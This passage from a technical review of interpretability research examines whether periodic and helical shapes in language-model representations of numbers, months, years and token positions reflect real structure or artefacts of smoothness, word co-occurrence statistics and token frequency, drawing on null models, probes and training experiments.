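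These methods carry over to embeddings, but a temperature record is a single series, while embeddings contain hundreds, one for each coordinate. Allen and Smith note that with many parallel series, the top components of pure red noise look like well-defined sine waves and hardly change from one artificial dataset to the next. A clean-looking wave is therefore very weak evidence of a period. However, accidental peaks in separate coordinates tend to average out, so a peak that remains is more convincing than it would be in a single series.

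### A matched null for curve detectors

In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) applied a null model to InceptionV1, an image-recognition network with neurons that respond to curves at particular orientations. They trained a dictionary in which each item is a block of up to 16 directions instead of the usual one. One block was active for curves at every orientation.

They then turned a synthetic curve through 360 degrees in 1,800 steps and recorded the block's contribution at each step. Since the last orientation leads back to the first, the contributions form a closed loop, and a Fourier transform splits the loop into harmonics that go around once, twice, three times and so on per full turn of the curve. The first harmonic held 58.9 percent of the variance, the second 18.3 percent and the third 12.0 percent.

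A Fourier transform can fit any closed loop with enough harmonics, so Fel and colleagues needed to show that the higher ones weren't an artefact. For each of 200 draws of white noise, they kept the first harmonic of the block's input, replaced everything else with noise of equal energy, and passed the result through the same block. The second and third harmonics then held about 0.04 percent each, so the real values were 470 and 314 times higher.

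This rules out white noise. It doesn't rule out smoothness, which is the likelier alternative, because similar orientations should produce similar responses. A random walk that closes into a loop has variance proportional to $1/k^2$ in harmonic $k$, which gives a very different comparison:

| Harmonic | Measured | White-noise null | Closed random walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.9% | 65.6% | 60.8% |
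| 2 | 18.3% | 0.04% | 15.2% |
| 3 | 12.0% | 0.04% | 6.8% |
| 4 | 7.2% | 0.04% | 3.8% |

The second harmonic is 1.2 times as high as in the closed walk, and the third is 1.8 times as high. The measured variance also falls steadily from one harmonic to the next, so no harmonic is a spike. The network's responses do contain these harmonics, and Fel and colleagues make a good case that later layers could read them. But any smooth loop that isn't a perfect circle will have some second and third harmonic, and the factors of 470 and 314 mostly measure how much a smooth loop differs from white noise.

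### Why shuffling doesn't settle it

Shuffling the order, as Kantamneni and Tegmark did, is the easiest control to run, but it destroys smoothness along with any period. A gentle arc with no period would also be harder to fit after shuffling. Shuffling does show that a flexible formula can't fit just anything.

Shuffling has even less effect on PCA because it moves only the labels. The plot keeps its shape, but the numbers are in the wrong places along it.

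Partial shuffles could better separate a period from smoothness. One version shuffles the numbers within each ten, so that 30 to 39 come in random order, then 40 to 49 in random order. This keeps the approximate size at each position but scrambles the last digit. Another version shuffles whole tens, so that 70 to 79 might come before 20 to 29. This breaks up the smooth progression in size but keeps the last digit at every position, which preserves all the power at periods 10, 5 and 2. A helix fit that survived the second shuffle but not the first would depend mainly on the last digit.

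### The periods of numbers

The eigenvalue formula of Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein shows how much of each period a random walk would contain over the numbers 0 to 99. For $n$ items the eigenvalues add up to $(n^2-1)/6$, or 1,666.5 here, and the cosine with period $T$ is component $200/T$. Its share of the variance is therefore

$$\frac{1}{1666.5}\cdot\frac{1}{2\left[1-\cos(2\pi/T)\right]}.$$

| Period | Component | Share in PCA | Share in a Fourier spectrum |
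|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 15.2% | 61% |
| 10 | 20 | 0.16% | 0.63% |
| 5 | 40 | 0.04% | 0.17% |
| 2 | 99 (the nearest) | 0.015% | 0.03% |

The Fourier shares are larger mainly because they count the sine as well as the cosine. At period 100, the sine alone accounts for about 46 percent, because one cycle of a sine over the whole range looks a lot like a sloping line and so captures much of the walk's overall drift.

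Smoothness doesn't explain the peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in the number vectors of GPT-J and many other models. A smooth sequence should have 3.6 times less power at period 5 than at period 10, and about 3 times less again at period 2, with no peak at any of them. Momentum would reduce the power at these periods further, and a pull towards the centre would flatten the spectrum without adding a peak.

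The size of a share isn't enough by itself to show a period. If each number's vector also has an unrelated random part, that part spreads its variance evenly, about 1 percent to each of the 99 components. This is already more than six times the walk's share at period 10. A 1 percent share at period 10 wouldn't be evidence of a period if periods 9.1 and 11.1 had the same share, so the main evidence is the comparison with neighbouring frequencies.

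Smoothness, by contrast, predicts a large period-100 component over 0 to 99, whether or not the model counts in hundreds. In Kantamneni and Tegmark's fit, the waves get larger as the period gets longer. A random walk gives the same order, and its period-100 cosine is about ten times the height of its period-10 cosine.

A longer range of numbers would allow a fair test of period 100. Llama 3 has single tokens for 0 to 999, enough for ten full cycles. Over that range, the neighboring frequencies have periods of about 111 and 91, and a smooth sequence would have no peak at 100. Fu and colleagues computed spectra over this range, but they discuss only the spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10.

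### The waves of positions

The simplest test for positions is whether similarity rises again as distance grows. In red noise, average similarity never does. Steadily declining similarity would therefore not produce oscillation as strong and regular as Luo and Love found in every size of GPT-2.

This doesn't extend to every model with a position table. In the GPT-2 versions trained on neuroscience articles, similarity dips below zero once and returns, and a single broad bend is much weaker evidence of a period. Subtracting the mean vector first makes the dip unavoidable, because each row of the Gram matrix then sums to zero, so positive similarity to near neighbours has to be balanced by negative similarity elsewhere. Similarity is also noisier at long distances, because a table of 1,024 positions has 1,014 pairs ten apart but only 24 a thousand apart. Luo and Love compared these models with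 an untrained table, which is a white-noise control and so has the same limitation as the one for InceptionV1.

The closest published analysis of smoothness in GPT-2 is by Song and Zhong (2023), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*. They averaged the vectors at each position over thousands of texts, layer by layer, and found continuous curves that often spiral. They also proved that a smooth Gram matrix leads to this kind of shape. If $\hat G_k$ is a suitable approximation to the Gram matrix $G$ built from only the $k$ slowest cosine waves, then for $n$ positions

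$$\frac{1}{n}\left\lVert G-\hat G_k\right\rVert \le \frac{6}{(8k)^m}\,D_m,$$

where $D_m$ measures how abruptly the similarities change, using differences of order $m$. The smaller the changes, the fewer waves it takes. With $m=2$, doubling the number of waves cuts the bound to a quarter.

In GPT-2, the ten lowest frequencies accounted for 99.7 percent of the squared strength of this matrix. That fits smoothness very well, but it doesn't distinguish a smooth sequence from a slow helix, because ten cosines of this kind allow up to about five cycles over the text, enough for a helix with a few turns. A plain random walk would also pass, with more than 99.9 percent of its squared variance in the first ten components.

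Song and Zhong show that position vectors aren't always smooth. They trained a small transformer on addition problems written digit by digit, and its position vectors had a visibly broken Gram matrix, with only about half of the squared strength in the ten lowest frequencies.

No published study appears to have tested GPT-2's position table against artificial smooth data, such as red noise. The test would be easy to run, since the table is public and the artificial data takes seconds to generate. It would need to leave out the first hundred positions, which are spaced unusually far apart, and confine the artificial vectors to roughly 40 of the 768 coordinates, about as many as GPT-2 uses for position. Red noise spread over all 768 would contain fewer chance waves than the real table could, so an ordinary fluctuation in the table would look like a period.

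## Curves predicted from the statistics of text

Karkada and colleagues found that how often two months appear near each other in Wikipedia depends mainly on how far apart they are in the calendar. The same is true of historical years. From this they derive the circle formed by representations of months and the rippled curve formed by those of years, including the relative size of each ripple.

### From word counts to vectors

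The derivation starts with word embedding models such as word2vec, a method from 2013 that gives each word one vector and learns it only from which words appear near which. These models have no attention and no stack of layers, and they never answer a question about dates. Let $P_i$ be the frequency of word $i$, and $P_{ij}$ the frequency with which words $i$ and $j$ appear close together. The normalized co-occurrence matrix is

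$$M^\star_{ij}=\frac{P_{ij}-P_iP_j}{\tfrac12\,(P_{ij}+P_iP_j)}\;\approx\;\log\frac{P_{ij}}{P_iP_j}.$$

An entry is 0 if two words appear together as often as chance predicts, 1 if three times as often, and −1 if a third as often.

Karkada had shown with other co-authors in 2025 that training word2vec roughly amounts to finding vectors whose dot products match this matrix. A model with $d$ dimensions keeps the $d$ strongest eigenvectors. If $\Phi_{i\mu}$ is the entry for word $i$ in eigenvector $\mu$, and $\Lambda_\mu$ is the eigenvalue, the word's coordinate is

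$$W_{i\mu}=\Phi_{i\mu}\sqrt{|\Lambda_\mu|}.$$

This is the same procedure that turns a Gram matrix into a PCA plot, but the matrix comes from word counts, so a pattern in the counts becomes a shape in the vectors. Karkada and colleagues used a vocabulary of 25,000 words and counted pairs up to 16 words apart in 3.37 million English Wikipedia articles, giving closer pairs more weight.

### A loop for months, an open curve for years

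If the entry for two months depends only on the interval between them, so that January and March have the same value as June and August, then the months' block of the matrix has constant diagonals. Because the year wraps around, the block's eigenvectors are sines and cosines with a whole number of cycles per year. In the Wikipedia counts, the entries follow this rule closely and fall roughly exponentially with the interval. The main exception is a month's co-occurrence with itself, which shifts all the eigenvalues by the same amount but doesn't change the eigenvectors.

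To get the size of each wave, place the items on a scale from −1 to 1 and let similarity at distance $\Delta$ be $e^{-\Delta/\sigma}$. (On a loop, this is summed over repeated trips around it, since January is near both the previous and the following April.) For a long sequence, the wave with wavenumber $k_n$ has amplitude

$$a_n=\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma}{1+\sigma^2k_n^2}}.$$

On a loop, $k_n=\pi n$, and each amplitude applies to both a sine and a cosine. On an open line, the ends shift the wavenumbers, which become the successive solutions of

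$$\tan k=-\sigma k\ \ (n\text{ odd}),\qquad \tan k=\frac{k}{1+\sigma(1+\sigma)k^2}\ \ (n\text{ even}).$$

The odd components are sines around the midpoint, and the even ones are cosines with their mean subtracted.

Take $\sigma=0.5$ as an example. Similarity then falls to 37 percent over three months of the calendar, or over 80 years in the period from 1700 to 2020. The formulas give:

| $n$ | Loop: cycles | Loop: amplitude | Open line: cycles | Open line: amplitude |
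|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.30 | 1.11 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.21 | 1.62 | 0.37 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.16 | 2.06 | 0.29 |

On the loop, the pair of waves with one cycle per year accounts for 54 percent of the variance, so the top two components show a circle. The next component has two cycles per year and bends the circle into a saddle. On the open line, the first three components account for 35, 20 and 11 percent of the variance.

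Both curves also arise outside language. With $\sigma=2$, the open-line formula gives the horseshoe that Diaconis and colleagues derived for legislators, and as $\sigma$ grows, the components approach the cosines of a random walk. But Karkada and colleagues estimate $\sigma$ from the word counts instead of choosing it to fit the vectors, so their curves are predictions.

### How well the predictions hold

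For the years 1700 to 2020, plotting any two components of the Wikipedia embeddings against each other gives a Lissajous curve close to the predicted one. The curves have small kinks at the two World Wars, because Wikipedia has so many articles about those years that their co-occurrences don't depend only on how far apart two years are, as the theory assumes. Karkada and colleagues also treated dates such as "January 1" as single words, and all 365 dates traced the expected curves.

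The theory predicts the frequencies and relative amplitudes well, but usually not the absolute amplitudes. The co-occurrence matrix has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones, but the Gram matrix of the trained vectors can't have any negative ones. The trained vectors therefore reproduce a version of the co-occurrence matrix with every eigenvalue made positive, and computing that version requires the counts for the whole vocabulary. Karkada and colleagues instead estimated $\sigma$ from the original matrix, which is simpler.

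Karkada and colleagues found similar curves in the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, using prompts such as "In the year 1776". The word2vec-style vector for "May" lies off the circle of months because "may" is also a verb, and they left it out when they computed the PCA directions. In Gemma, the prompt "The month of the year is May" removes the ambiguity, and the distortion fades over the layers.

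In Gemma, years that share their last one or two digits, such as 1735, 1835 and 1935, also have similar vectors, because the tokenizer splits numbers into single digits. A steady decline in similarity can't produce this periodic pattern, which is added to the smooth curve.

The proofs cover only word embeddings, and the agreement with Gemma is an empirical finding. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) offers a partial explanation for this agreement. It reports that attention averaged over a corpus correlates strongly with co-occurrence statistics, so real transformers may build on much the same counts.

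Places are harder because they are unevenly spaced in two dimensions, so Karkada and colleagues had to compute the eigenvectors numerically. For the 48 contiguous US states, the top components vary slowly across the map, as predicted. In Gemma, however, the first component separated two-token names, such as "New York", from the rest, and the researchers set it aside.

### Reading a year from waves

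Linear probes can read the year of a historical event from a language model's vectors. Karkada and colleagues show that the waves alone make this possible, because a probe can add up sines to approximate a straight line, as a Fourier series does. The model therefore need not store time along a straight line for the probe to work. On a long loop cut at one point, a single sine accounts for 61 percent of the variance in position, five sines for 89 percent and ten for 94 percent. On the open line with $\sigma=0.5$, the first component alone accounts for 92 percent.

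They tested this on the embeddings of the years 1900 to 2020, training each probe on 60 years and testing it on the rest. As they gave the probe more components, its training error fell at about the predicted rate. When the number of components reached the number of training years, the training error vanished and the test error rose sharply, which is a standard sign of overfitting. Regularization (a penalty on large weights) removed this rise. An accurate linear probe is therefore weak evidence for the separate linear term in a generalized helix, since a rippled curve without that term would also allow an accurate probe.

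### Deleting the months' own co-occurrences

Karkada and colleagues tested whether the circle of months comes entirely from sentences that mention two months together, such as lists and date ranges. They set every month-month entry of the matrix to zero, as if months appeared together only as often as chance predicts, and computed embeddings with 1,000 dimensions. The months still formed a circle in the right order, again with "May" left out of the PCA, and their dot products were close to the deleted values.

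The explanation lies in the rest of the vocabulary. "Ski" appears with "December" more than with "August", while "beach" and "hurricane" do the reverse. Suppose each seasonal word $i$ has a time of year $t_i$ at which it is most common, so that its frequency at time $t$ is

$$P(i\mid t)=P(i)\,[1+g(t-t_i)],$$

where $g$ is a bump centred on zero. If the season is the only link between two such words, their co-occurrence depends only on $t_i-t_j$. The yearly wave is then an eigenvector that extends over all the seasonal words, and its eigenvalue grows in proportion to their number. Changing the 144 entries for the months barely affects it. The number of dimensions also matters, because a model with far fewer dimensions than words keeps the strong shared patterns and has little room for local exceptions.

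Karkada and colleagues checked this with a much smaller matrix of only the twelve months and ten highly seasonal words. The months came out in the right order even though the month-month entries were still zero. The months lost their order when the number words "one" to "seventeen" replaced the seasonal words. Random vocabulary words also helped recover the order, but less than seasonal ones.

This is strong evidence that the circle reflects the seasons in general, not just sentences about months. But the researchers edited a table of counts rather than retraining a language model on edited text, so the result for transformers is an inference.

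### Symmetries other than shifts

*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends the argument from shifts along a line or loop to any symmetry group, meaning a set of transformations that one can combine and undo. If applying the same transformation to two words leaves their co-occurrence unchanged, the group determines the possible coordinates, just as shifts lead to sines and cosines. In Bach's 371 chorales, transposing or inverting two chords together roughly preserves how often they occur near each other, and this symmetry accounts for 82 percent of the variation in the matrix for the 24 major and minor chords. The theory then predicts interleaved circles of major and minor chords, the strongest of which is the circle of fifths from music theory. The chord embeddings match the prediction with an average cosine similarity of 0.98. However,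 Storan and colleagues took the sizes of the waves from the same counts that produced the embeddings, so the close match supports the symmetry but isn't an independent prediction of the sizes. For stars and constellations, the symmetry is rotation of the sky, and the predicted coordinates are spherical harmonics, the equivalent of sine waves on a sphere. The researchers found these in the activations of Mistral Large 2, a 123-billion-parameter language model, and more faintly in word counts from four old stargazing guides. They caution that many families of words will have no such symmetry.

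### An artefact or a learned curve?

Training on text places January's vector closer to February's than to July's in the full space, and PCA only chooses the axes along which this arrangement looks like a set of waves. The circle of months therefore differs from Shinn's phantom oscillations, which can fairly be called artefacts of PCA because they exist only in the plot.

The curve is generic, so finding it is not evidence that training favoured a particular period or that a later layer rotates anything. For example, the months form a circle in word embeddings even though the model that produces them has no mechanism for calendar arithmetic.

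Later layers of a language model may still use a curve that arose from the statistics of text. Karkada and colleagues think that models do, though it is disputed whether Llama uses its circular representation of months to add them.

The theory also provides a more realistic baseline than a random walk. A researcher can estimate the steady decline in co-occurrence from text, compute the curve it implies, and see which features of the model's representations remain unexplained. For representations of years, these are the kinks at the wars and the effect of shared digits in Gemma. For integers, they are the periods 2, 5 and 10, which would require co-occurrence to rise again at regular intervals.

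### Could the same argument explain position curves?

Position numbers aren't words in the text, so they have no co-occurrence matrix, and Karkada and colleagues don't claim to explain position embeddings. Extending their argument to positions requires another source of symmetry, which could be the way developers cut training text into windows. If a window can start anywhere in a document, the tokens at positions 12 and 15 are related in much the same way, on average, as those at positions 512 and 515. The statistics that help predict the next token then depend mainly on the offset between tokens. If training gives position vectors dot products that depend only on the offset and fall steadily as it grows, the same mathematics yields the same waves. Existing evidence tests only parts of this extension.

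In *The Case for Translation-Invariant Self-Attention in Transformer-Based Language Models*, Wennberg and Henter (2021) measured how well a matrix with constant diagonals fits the dot products between position vectors. In ALBERT, versions trained for longer fit better, and models with a better fit tended to score higher on language tasks. When they added a learned function of the offset alone to ALBERT's attention, the largest version they tried improved on seven of eight tasks. The offset is evidently useful, and the position table seems to become more symmetric with training.

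The extension is also consistent with the small transformer that Song and Zhong trained on addition, whose position vectors weren't smooth. In a problem such as "a+b=c", a digit's role depends on its place, so shifting everything along changes which information is useful. The researchers report similar results for versions with relative position embeddings.

*On the Geometry of Positional Encodings in Transformers* (Cirrincione, 2026) comes closest to a direct test, but it uses a different statistic, the mix of words found at each position. It shows that if the difference in this mix between two positions depends only on their offset, the vectors that best reproduce these differences are approximately sinusoidal. In a pretrained BERT, however, the distances between position vectors had a correlation of only 0.168 with the differences measured in sentences from film reviews.

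This is weak evidence against the extension, because BERT had learned its position vectors from other text. The statistic may also be the wrong one. If windows start at arbitrary points, every position has nearly the same mix of words, so the useful regularities would be in pairs of tokens, which Cirrincione's measure leaves out.

GPT-2 is harder to explain from the statistics of text. The similarity between its positions rises and falls repeatedly, and text could produce this pattern only if it made some offsets more useful than others at regular intervals. That is unlikely, because Luo and Love found that the peaks move with model size.

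## Training experiments on the periods of numbers

The periods 2, 5 and 10 in number vectors can come from the fact that people write round numbers far more often than other numbers. A steady decline in co-occurrence can't produce these periods. Fu and colleagues found spikes at the same periods in plain counts of number tokens. They then trained models on altered text to find out what else is needed for a linear probe to read the last digit.

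### Spikes in every model and in the raw counts

Fu and colleagues computed spectra for transformers such as GPT-2, Llama 4 and DeepSeek-V3, for recurrent language models such as Mamba and xLSTM, and for GloVe and FastText, two older methods that give each word one fixed vector. All the spectra had spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10. These systems have little in common except that they learned from human-written text, so the spikes are weak evidence about any particular design.

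The counts are periodic because people round. Woodin, Winter and colleagues (2023), in *Large-scale patterns of number use in spoken and written English*, examined 1.7 million numbers in the British National Corpus, a collection of British texts and transcripts from the late twentieth century. The number 100 occurs 14,819 times, compared with 881 for 99 and 429 for 101. In their statistical model of numbers up to a million, which holds size and other kinds of roundness fixed, multiples of ten are about twelve times as frequent as other numbers, while being a multiple of five makes almost no difference by itself.

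Even if only the multiples of ten stood out, counts like these would have spikes at periods 5 and 2, because a pattern with one sharp bump every ten numbers has equal power at periods 10, 5, 3.3, 2.5 and 2. A spike at period 2 can therefore appear without people preferring even numbers.

Token frequency probably enters the vectors through the model's output. A language model scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of its final state with that token's output vector, so it can favour common tokens by giving their vectors a larger component in some shared direction. *Understanding Token Probability Encoding in Output Embeddings* (2024) reports such a direction and finds that models learn token frequency very early in training. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) also finds one, spread over many coordinates instead of in a single neuron. The models that Fu and colleagues trained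 use the same table for input and output, so periodic token counts would put a periodic component into the input vectors too. But frequency can do little more than set round numbers apart, and is nearly useless for telling a number that ends in 3 from one that ends in 7.

### Why a spike isn't enough

To see when a probe can read the remainder, write each number as $n = r + mT$, where $r$ is the remainder and $m$ counts the complete blocks of $T$. For 37 and $T=10$, $r$ is 7 and $m$ is 3. Let $e(n)$ be the vector for $n$, $\mu_r$ the average vector of the numbers with remainder $r$ (the class $C_r$), and $\mu$ the average of all $N$ vectors. Two quantities matter:

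$$s_B=\frac1T\sum_r\lVert\mu_r-\mu\rVert^2,\qquad s_W=\frac1N\sum_r\sum_{n\in C_r}\lVert e(n)-\mu_r\rVert^2.$$

The between-class scatter $s_B$ measures how far apart the class averages are, and the identity given earlier for last digits relates it to the power at period $T$ and its harmonics. The within-class scatter $s_W$ measures how widely the numbers spread around their own class average. If $N$ is a multiple of $T$, $s_W$ equals the power at all the other nonzero frequencies, divided by $N$. The spectrum determines both totals, but not the directions of the scatter.

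With no power at period $T$ or its harmonics, all the class averages are equal. A probe fitted by logistic regression then has zero weights and does no better than chance. Fu and colleagues state this for every linear probe, which is slightly too strong. For example, if the even numbers 0, 2 and 4 are at −1, −1 and 2 on a line, and the odd numbers 1, 3 and 5 are at 1, 1 and −2, both averages are zero, but a hand-chosen cut at zero classifies four of the six numbers correctly.

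To show that a spike isn't sufficient, Fu and colleagues place each number at a single point on a line,

$$e(n)=Ar+Bm.$$

Take $T=3$, the numbers 0 to 8, and $A=10$:

| | $B=1$ | $B=100$ |
|---|---|---|
| Remainder 0 | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 100, 200 |
| Remainder 1 | 10, 11, 12 | 10, 110, 210 |
| Remainder 2 | 20, 21, 22 | 20, 120, 220 |
| Between-class scatter | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| Within-class scatter | 0.67 | 6,667 |
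| Power at period 3 and its harmonic | 600 | 600 |
| Best linear probe | 9 of 9 correct | 5 of 9 correct |

Changing $B$ leaves the power at period 3 exactly as it was. With $B=1$, the three classes form separate clusters, and two cuts divide them. With $B=100$, the remainders run 0, 1, 2, 0, 1, 2, 0, 1, 2 along the line. A linear probe with three classes can cut the line into at most three stretches, one for each class, so it must get most of the later repetitions wrong. In general, its accuracy is at most

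$$\frac{N/T+T-1}{N},$$

which is 10.9 percent for a thousand numbers and $T=10$, barely above the 10 percent of blind guessing.

The example works only because both terms lie along the same line. (The web summary by Fu and colleagues places them on independent axes, but a probe could then ignore the $B$ axis and read every remainder.) Real vectors have hundreds of dimensions, so a probe can look for a direction along which the classes differ a lot and the members of each class vary little. The Fisher discriminant is the highest ratio of between-class to within-class scatter along any direction, and it can differ greatly between two sets of vectors with identical spectra.

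### The same text, different models

Fu and colleagues trained four kinds of model from scratch on about 10 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. The models had roughly 300 million parameters (232 million for the LSTM), and every integer from 0 to 999 was a single token. A linear probe on a transformer with 1,024 numbers per vector can fit almost any labelling of those thousand integers, so only the probe's accuracy on integers left out of its training means much.

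They report Cohen's kappa, which rescales accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and perfect classification scores 100 percent:

$$\kappa=\frac{\text{accuracy}-1/T}{1-1/T}.$$

At $T=10$, a kappa of 85 percent means the probe gets about 87 percent of last digits right. The table gives kappa at $T=10$ for two optimizers, which are rules for updating a model's weights based on its errors.

| Model | Muon | AdamW |
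|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 85.4% | 72.1% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 77.8% | 69.7% |
| Mamba-2 | 76.7% | 80.1% |
| LSTM, 12 layers | not reported | about 0 |

Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2 are recent recurrent designs, which read text one token at a time and carry a state forward. They separate the digits nearly as well as the transformer does, so attention isn't essential for this task. Neither optimizer is better for every design.

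The LSTM has a larger spike at period 10 than the transformer, but its Fisher discriminant is about a hundred times smaller. Its spectrum also closely resembles that of the token counts, which suggests that its number vectors encode little beyond how often each number appears. Cutting the LSTM from 12 layers to 4 made no difference. Adding residual connections, which give the LSTM a residual stream like a transformer's, raised kappa to 39 percent at $T=10$ and 85 percent at $T=2$, so recurrence alone doesn't explain the original LSTM's lower kappa. A deep LSTM without residual connections is hard to train, and the original may have learned less about text in general.

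Word2vec reached 29.3 percent on the same text, and PPMI, which is computed directly from a table of co-occurrence counts, reached 27.1 percent. PPMI largely corrects for how common each token is, so the words around a number must contain some information about its last digit.

The transformer's scores also depend on the divisor $T$. With Muon, kappa was 96.1 percent for $T=2$, 63.5 for $T=5$ and 34.9 for $T=4$, and near zero for 3, 7 and 9. The score for 5 is oddly low. A number's last digit determines its remainder modulo 5, so the vectors must contain more information about that remainder than the probe extracted.

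Kappa was above 98 percent for periods 2, 5 and 10 in eight pretrained models, from the smallest GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3 with 671 billion parameters. DeepSeek-V3 also reached 84 percent for period 7 and 92 percent for period 9, where most of the others were near chance. For the result at period 7, the theorem requires only some power at that period rather than a visible spike, and almost any set of vectors has some.

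### Changing what the model can learn from text

Fu and colleagues next kept the transformer and its optimizer fixed and took away parts of the information in the text. The spikes stayed almost identical throughout, while the probe's score at $T=10$ fell:

| Condition | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Original text, context of 1,024 tokens | 85.4% |
| At most eight numbers within view of one another | 77.2% |
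| Context of 64 tokens | 72.0% |
| At most two numbers within view of one another | 53.0% |
| Context of 8 tokens | 51.7% |
| Context of 4 tokens | 47.4% |
| Only one number in view | 45.0% |
| Context of 2 tokens | 40.6% |
| Numbers swapped between texts | 28.8% |
| Numbers resampled by frequency | about 0 |

In the most informative change, resampling, Fu and colleagues replaced every number token with a random draw from all the number tokens in the corpus, so 100 remained much more common than 99 but no longer appeared in any particular kind of sentence. The model still developed the spikes, but the probe fell to chance. Token frequency is therefore enough to produce the spikes, but a model needs more information to separate the digits.

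Part of that information comes from the surrounding words. Fu and colleagues kept the words in place but replaced the numbers with a run of numbers from other documents, in its original order. This could preserve a list such as 10, 20, 30, but it broke the link between each number and the words around it. The probe then got only about 36 percent of last digits right.

Other numbers in the text also help. In the one-number condition, Fu and colleagues left the text unchanged but divided each passage into segments containing one number and restricted attention to within each segment. The model could still learn which words go with which numbers, and the probe got about half the last digits right. Allowing up to eight numbers in a segment closed most of the remaining gap. The two sources must overlap to some extent, since the probe scores well above chance with either one alone.

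Even a context of two tokens, in which the model sees only the token before the one it predicts, gives a kappa of 40.6 percent. This is partly easy to understand, because words like "nearly" tend to come before round numbers. Woodin and colleagues point out that people write "nearly 100" for 99 and "over 100" for 103. It's much less obvious which words distinguish 33 from 37, and the data changes were too coarse to show this.

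### Models trained only on addition

Transformers can also learn readable digits without training on text. Fu and colleagues trained 300-million-parameter transformers from random weights on only addition problems, using two random seeds for each optimizer. In one version, the numbers had up to nine digits, which the tokenizer split into groups of three. Both optimizers produced sharp spikes and near-perfect probe scores for 2, 5 and 10.

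Splitting the numbers creates a problem that wraps around. To add 12,745 and 3,618, the model has to produce the token 363 in the last place, because 745 and 618 make 1,363 and the thousand carries over. If $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the tokens in place $i$ and $\gamma_i$ is the incoming carry, 0 or 1, the answer's token is

$$c_i=(a_i+b_i+\gamma_i)\bmod 1000.$$

In the other version, both numbers and their sum were at most 999, so every number was one token and no sum wrapped around. The training problems would be the same under addition modulo 1,111. The spectra varied with the optimizer and the seed, and the probes stayed near chance. Under AdamW, one run suddenly began to solve unseen problems after about 1.6 billion tokens, while the other never did. Zhou and colleagues had likewise found no spikes in a GPT-2 XL trained from scratch on single-token sums, although it got most of them right.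 A network can evidently learn to add single-token numbers without the periods that appear after training on text.

The nine-digit and three-digit versions differ in more than tokenization, since the three-digit version has only about 500,000 distinct problems. Fu and colleagues ran a better test by training on six-digit addition with two tokenizers, one that split numbers into groups of three digits and one that kept most of them whole. Only the first led to spikes and readable remainders. This comparison is also imperfect, because a tokenizer with a separate token for most six-digit numbers gives the model far more vectors to learn and far fewer examples of each.

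Fu and colleagues argue that pressure to add modulo 1,000 leads to power at every period that divides 1,000. This can't fully explain why the power concentrates at periods 2, 5 and 10, because every frequency in the spectrum of the thousand numbers from 0 to 999 is a harmonic of period 1,000.

Changing the base of the number system gives another clue:

| Base | Remainders a probe could read |
|---|---|
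| 10 | 2, 5 and 10 |
| 15 | 3, 5 and 15 |
| 16 | None |

Periods 2, 5 and 10 are therefore not built into transformers. Fu and colleagues explain the pattern with the Chinese remainder theorem, which makes a remainder modulo 10 equivalent to a pair of remainders modulo 2 and 5. A model can work on the two separately and combine the results. The same holds for 15, with 3 and 5, but 16 has no factors that allow such a split. This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't account for why, in base 16, the model didn't learn parity in a form the probe could read. Parity would have been a valid shortcut there too, because in any base, whether a sum is even depends only on whether the two numbers are even.

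### Frequency as a second null model

Unlike smoothness, frequency predicts peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10. A model could store both by placing each number's size along a smooth curve and its frequency along one further direction. Its vectors would then have a linear trend and all the expected peaks, which are the main features of the generalized helix, but the last digits would not be arranged in a circle.

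Tests against red noise can't rule out that the spikes come from token frequency, because red noise has no spikes. The comparison needs to include the spectrum of the token counts or, better, a model trained on resampled text. Without training a new model, a researcher could estimate the frequency direction in an existing one, remove it, and check whether the spikes remain. In a real circle with period 10, the sine and cosine components should also have similar strength and point in different directions, whereas a single frequency direction can produce only a line.

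Frequency isn't the whole explanation in the eight large pretrained models, since a probe can read a number's last digit from its vector almost perfectly. This is evidence that the digits are separable, but not that they lie on a helix, because the probe would work as well if the digits were encoded in ten unrelated directions as it would if they lay on a circle.

### Readable digits and their use

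Separable digits are associated with faster learning. Fu and colleagues further trained the transformer trained on the original text and the one trained on resampled numbers, this time on six-digit and nine-digit addition. Both had spikes, but the first learned much faster. However, resampling had also removed nearly all the other information in the text about numbers, including which ones are large, so the last digits may not explain the difference.

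An earlier experiment by Zhou and colleagues has the same difficulty. GPT-2 small, trained from scratch on addition, got 53.95 percent of test problems right. When they instead gave it the pretrained model's token vectors, froze them, and trained all other weights from random starting values, accuracy rose to 100 percent in each of five runs. Pretrained number vectors are evidently very useful for addition, but the experiment replaced all the token vectors at once, so it can't show which of their properties mattered.

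A model may also not use information that probes can read from it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) compared probes with activation patching in vision transformers that count the objects in an image. In the final layer, probes could read the count accurately from the tokens covering the objects, but patching those tokens did not change the answer. In middle layers, patching these tokens did change the answer, although probes found little information about the count there.

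Arithmetic errors show a similar gap. Štefánik and colleagues trained probes to predict the correct result of a calculation from the model's internal state. A probe on at least one layer predicted the correct result for 94 percent of the divisions and 57 percent of the subtractions that the model got wrong. These figures probably overstate how much the model had computed, because trying every layer gives the probes many chances and a probe may do part of the calculation itself.

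Models can also get additions wrong when they read the inputs correctly. In 92 to 99 percent of the additions that three Llama 3 models got wrong, Kadlčík and colleagues' sinusoidal probe had correctly decoded the token vectors of all the numbers involved.

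## Whether GPT-2 uses its positional helix

A linear probe can read position from GPT-2's table, but that doesn't show that the model needs the table to be a helix. The main proposal is that the helix lets an attention head (one of 12 units that work side by side in each attention layer of GPT-2 small) find the token $N$ places back by the same operation at every position. This would help with common phrases, which depend on which tokens stand next to each other, wherever they occur in the text. A commenter under *GPT-2′s positional embedding matrix is a helix* suggested that the operation could be a fixed rotation. *Positional Embeddings in a 2-layer attention-only transformer model* makes the same guess about its small model but doesn't test it.

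### The look-back rotation

The algebra is simplest for a circle with period $T$:

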